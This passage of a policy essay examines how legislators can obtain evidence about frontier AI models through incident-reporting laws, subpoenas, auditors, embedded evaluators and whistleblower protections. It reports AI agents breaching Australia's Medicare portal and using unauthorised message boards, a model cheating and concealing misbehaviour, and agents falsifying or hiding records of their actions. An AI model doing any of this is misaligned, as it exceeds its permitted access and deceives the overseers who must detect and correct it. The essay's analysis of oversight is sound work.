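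METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct partly reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, which suggests that it might also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaves much less, it may have improved, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't determine which, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems. A legislator who sees the rate of misconduct fall from one model to the next should ask how the company would know if the newer model were hiding it.

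### When a government tests a model in secret

Access becomes harder to get if an intelligence agency runs the test. Suppose the National Security Agency examines a model before release and finds that, without its safeguards, it can break into a type of control system used in power stations. The agency has good reason to classify the finding, which would tell an attacker what to try. The developer's description of how it built and protected the model is a trade secret, so the developer has a separate reason to withhold information.

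The intelligence committees could ask the agency for its finding, but they might have nothing from the developer to compare it with. The committees that write commercial AI law might not see material from either source. The general duty to report significant intelligence activities may not help, because an agency can argue that testing a commercial product isn't a significant intelligence activity. An outside evaluator such as METR could not check the result, and a company employee who thought the test was inadequate would have to comply with both the classification rules and a private contract.

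The company, meanwhile, can truthfully say that the government has examined its model. ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer defended the company's evaluations at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, partly by citing its work with the American and British governments. That work gave officials some access, but citing it doesn't show what they found or whether OpenAI acted on their findings.

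Giving executive agencies more access could widen the gap between what officials and legislators know. After the Hugging Face attack, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The request was sensible because those agencies have people who could use the information. But Congress would benefit only if the agencies had to report what they learned to it.

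An agreement between an agency and a company need not prevent Congress from seeing test results. Federal courts have allowed agencies to give trade secrets to congressional committees that formally request them, and the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't apply to Congress. Congress could also require that one named committee receive a short unclassified notice of every secret test, stating which version the agency tested, whether the safeguards were on and whether the model crossed any danger threshold. An attacker would learn little from the notice, and committee members would know that there was a full result they could request.

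### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

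| Stage | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| The breach, 19 June, to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | Up to 54 | For most of the time, apparently nobody |
| OpenAI's record to its email to the Australian government, 10 September | At least 29 | OpenAI |
| The email to the Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learning of it | 9 | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
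| Those officials learning of it to the parliamentary hearing, 6 October | 17 | The government, and from late September the public |

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia kept for security tips from the public. Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours and then needed several days to confirm the problem, so the government caused some of the delay.

At the hearing in Sydney, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had waited because "we wanted to understand more of the facts". He accepted that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear (The Straits Times' *OpenAI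 contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this. If the reporting period had started on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August. Under either deadline, Australia would have been told at least two weeks sooner. But OpenAI would still have taken 54 days to notice the incident, and it couldn't have reported it before then.

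A duty to search would deal with that longer delay, but it would be expensive. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. It has since said it has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents and is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. At that rate, a year of searching would cost over $180 million. OpenAI can probably afford that, but a small developer could not. The cost would be much lower if companies monitored their agents as they worked.

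The extent of the search also affects how much weight legislators should give a company's assurances. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites. That is stronger evidence if the company has searched most of its records than if it has sampled a few, so the committee needed to ask how many it had searched.

Parliament depended on others for information at every stage. OpenAI had no duty to tell Parliament about the breach, which the Prime Minister announced. The papers came out on 23 November, only after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them, and by then the committee had already questioned OpenAI without seeing them.

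### Legal routes to the information

| Route | What it can obtain | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | Incident reports within 15 days of discovery, and confidential summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| The European Union's AI Act | Documents, and access for the Commission's own tests, with fines for refusal | The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
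| The federal FRONTIER Act | Incident reports and audits of the largest developers | In committee, while one of its authors rewrites it |
| The federal AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports of incidents and some near misses | Proposed |
| A congressional subpoena | Documents and testimony that a committee can identify | Available now to a chair or committee majority, depending on the committee's rules |

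California comes closest to a notification law for internal models. Under the text Counsel Stack reproduces, an incident report must include a brief description of what happened and whether the developer was using the model internally. Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. State officials may pass incident reports on to the legislature, and from 2027 they must produce an anonymised annual summary. California's legislators therefore still rely on officials for this information, but developers are now legally required to give it to the state.

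But the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Medicare breach caused neither, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count without injuring anyone, but only if the deception shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

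Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* would drop the injury condition for loss of control and list it as an incident alongside theft of a model, catastrophic harm and dangerous deception of the developer. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive the reports, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Rep. Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would extend reporting to near misses in which luck, rather than the developer's safeguards, prevented a serious threat to national security or public safety. Near misses are especially useful to overseers because they expose a weakness before anyone gets hurt.

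A broader definition helps only if people agree on what it means. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for relying on terms such as "loss of control" that lack agreed methods of measurement. The framework would leave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop those methods later, with the companies it measures. The institute notes that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, the government had still not decided which incidents had to be reported. The methods would be hard to develop without the companies, which know the models best, but the companies shouldn't make the final decision on what they must report.

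The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its original text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the changes Trahan summarised on 19 November would let more protective state laws remain in force. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to them, and the bill will have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

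Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and, if these are not enough, test the model or appoint experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers over internal evaluations are much stronger than any American regulator's. But the Act gives the European Parliament no right to see what the Commission obtains, so members may have to rely on the Commission's account.

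### Letters, hearings and subpoenas

Legislators usually begin with a letter, which a company can answer late or in part. House members asked OpenAI to provide internal logs of the Hugging Face incident by 24 August 2026. OpenAI provided only some of them, on 31 August, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The missing logs matter more than the week's delay, because members can't judge what a partial set leaves out.

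Staff need to check even complete logs. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examined records of the attack and found that AI agents had looked for ways to change or hide the record of what they did. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some false entries of this kind, though on a small scale (MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026)). When CIA officials left things out of their cables, investigators could at least look for the officials. With an AI agent, staff need a second record that the agent could not alter, such as one kept by the network it used.

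Subpoenas will become easier to obtain in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and that several have promised to investigate AI companies. Raskin and Garcia, who in October could only request a briefing on the President's use of AI, would normally become committee chairs. But some incoming chairs have lobbied against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Developers may therefore face several committees that each see part of the evidence, as the intelligence agencies already do.

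The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a House group launched in November, plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community to assess AI incidents quickly. Caucuses can't issue subpoenas, so it will depend on what those contacts are willing to share.

Hearings put answers on the record, but members need to know what would make an answer inadequate. At the New York City Council, the Speaker, Julie Menin, asked four companies under oath to promise not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe. That promise would still allow OpenAI to release a model that failed an outside evaluation, provided OpenAI itself considered the model safe.

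OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon gave British legislators a more specific answer. He told a committee of MPs that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed enough (LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). He offered this as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously, and abandoning a major product is better evidence than a policy document. The obvious next step for the committee is to request the test results that led to the decision and the score that would have been good enough.

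### Auditors, embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers. A company monitors its own models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator assesses both, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports.

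None of those reports has to go to Congress. The accord is voluntary and sets no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose its own. Trump called it "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). The accord could still help a committee, because a signatory that follows it will have audit reports that the committee could subpoena.

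Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license independent verification organisations to regularly assess whether the largest developers were controlling catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, adds that GAO would report every year on whether these auditors remained independent of the companies they audit, and compares this with lessons from finance. GAO's report would also give Congress a source of information that neither the companies nor the Commerce Department controls.

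Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period, with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit them. The evaluators could watch how a model behaves during training and ask engineers about tests that were left out of reports. METR considers deep access necessary, and this arrangement comes much closer to it than testing a model shortly before release.

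The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how the terms of access can limit what outside investigators learn. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment. They mainly examined activity between 7 and 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. They did not review OpenAI's own investigation or establish when the company knew what was happening. According to Senator Josh Hawley, who opened a Senate inquiry in September, they also could not question the internal model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity. Representative Greg Casar objected that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for publication.

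Longer access would bring back the problem of capture, especially if evaluators depend on the company to invite them back. A government or legislature could reduce that dependence by choosing the evaluators and guaranteeing their access for a fixed term. Congress would also need its own technical advisers to understand the findings.

Better access won't make every result clear, because developers often can't explain what their models do. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, says the problem is getting worse as models become more powerful (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that agents work too fast and do too much for humans to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Auditors therefore have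 to test the monitoring systems as well as the models being monitored.

### Employees who complain

Intelligence agency employees have a legal route to the congressional committees, though a slow one. No equivalent federal law specifically covers AI developers' staff. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists AI whistleblower protection only as a proposal from Scott Wiener, a newly elected representative who wrote several of California's AI laws.

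California protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. They may tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These employees are the most likely to know about a worrying test result, but an engineer on another team who comes across it by chance does not get this protection.

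Utah considered giving whistleblowers a right to sue as part of a wider AI safety bill. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused it and OpenAI of caring more about beating competitors than about safety. His warning attracted senators' attention, but such a general accusation gives a committee little to verify. An employee who knows that a model failed a particular test could tell the committee which document to request, but would take a greater legal risk. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticises protects only reports of "severe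 risk" and doesn't define the term. Under a law like this, the employee has to guess whether the protection applies before speaking.

### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything about their evaluations. A test report may describe weaknesses that the company has not yet fixed, or how it protects a model from theft. A detailed biological test could help someone make a weapon. Publishing test questions also spoils them, because later models may learn the answers in training. Competitors can learn from the results what an unreleased product will do and how the company trained it.

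METR, which had to submit to OpenAI's review, accepts much of this. It thinks companies should be able to share technical details with evaluators in confidence, and that it is reasonable to check a report for accidental disclosures. If every detail became public, companies might show evaluators less, run fewer awkward tests or, like some CIA officers, write less down.

These arguments justify withholding particular details for a time. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the model version, the scoring rule or the number of failed runs, none of which would help anyone build a weapon. The security argument loses force when the company fixes the weakness, and the competitive argument loses much of its force once the product is on sale.

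Closed sessions can address most of the remaining concerns. A committee could hear about an unfixed weakness in private. It could also have a few cleared specialists review the dangerous parts of a biological test and tell members whether the results support the company's conclusion. Companies may fear leaks, particularly because members have legal protection for what they reveal in debate. But committees already receive weapon designs and the names of covert operations, and a developer's test scores seem unlikely to need stronger protection.

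With closed sessions alone, the public would have to rely on hints from members who can't explain them, as it does with secret programmes. Someone also has to publish a summary, and the company shouldn't decide alone what to remove from it. Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its account of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, answered that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Readers can't settle that dispute because they see only the published version.

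A reviewer whom the company did not choose could compare the full report with the published one and say whether anything left out would change the conclusions. The evaluator's contract should support this review. OpenAI could keep the right to remove a line of code or the description of an unfixed weakness from METR's next evaluation, but it should give up the right to block METR's conclusion about risk.
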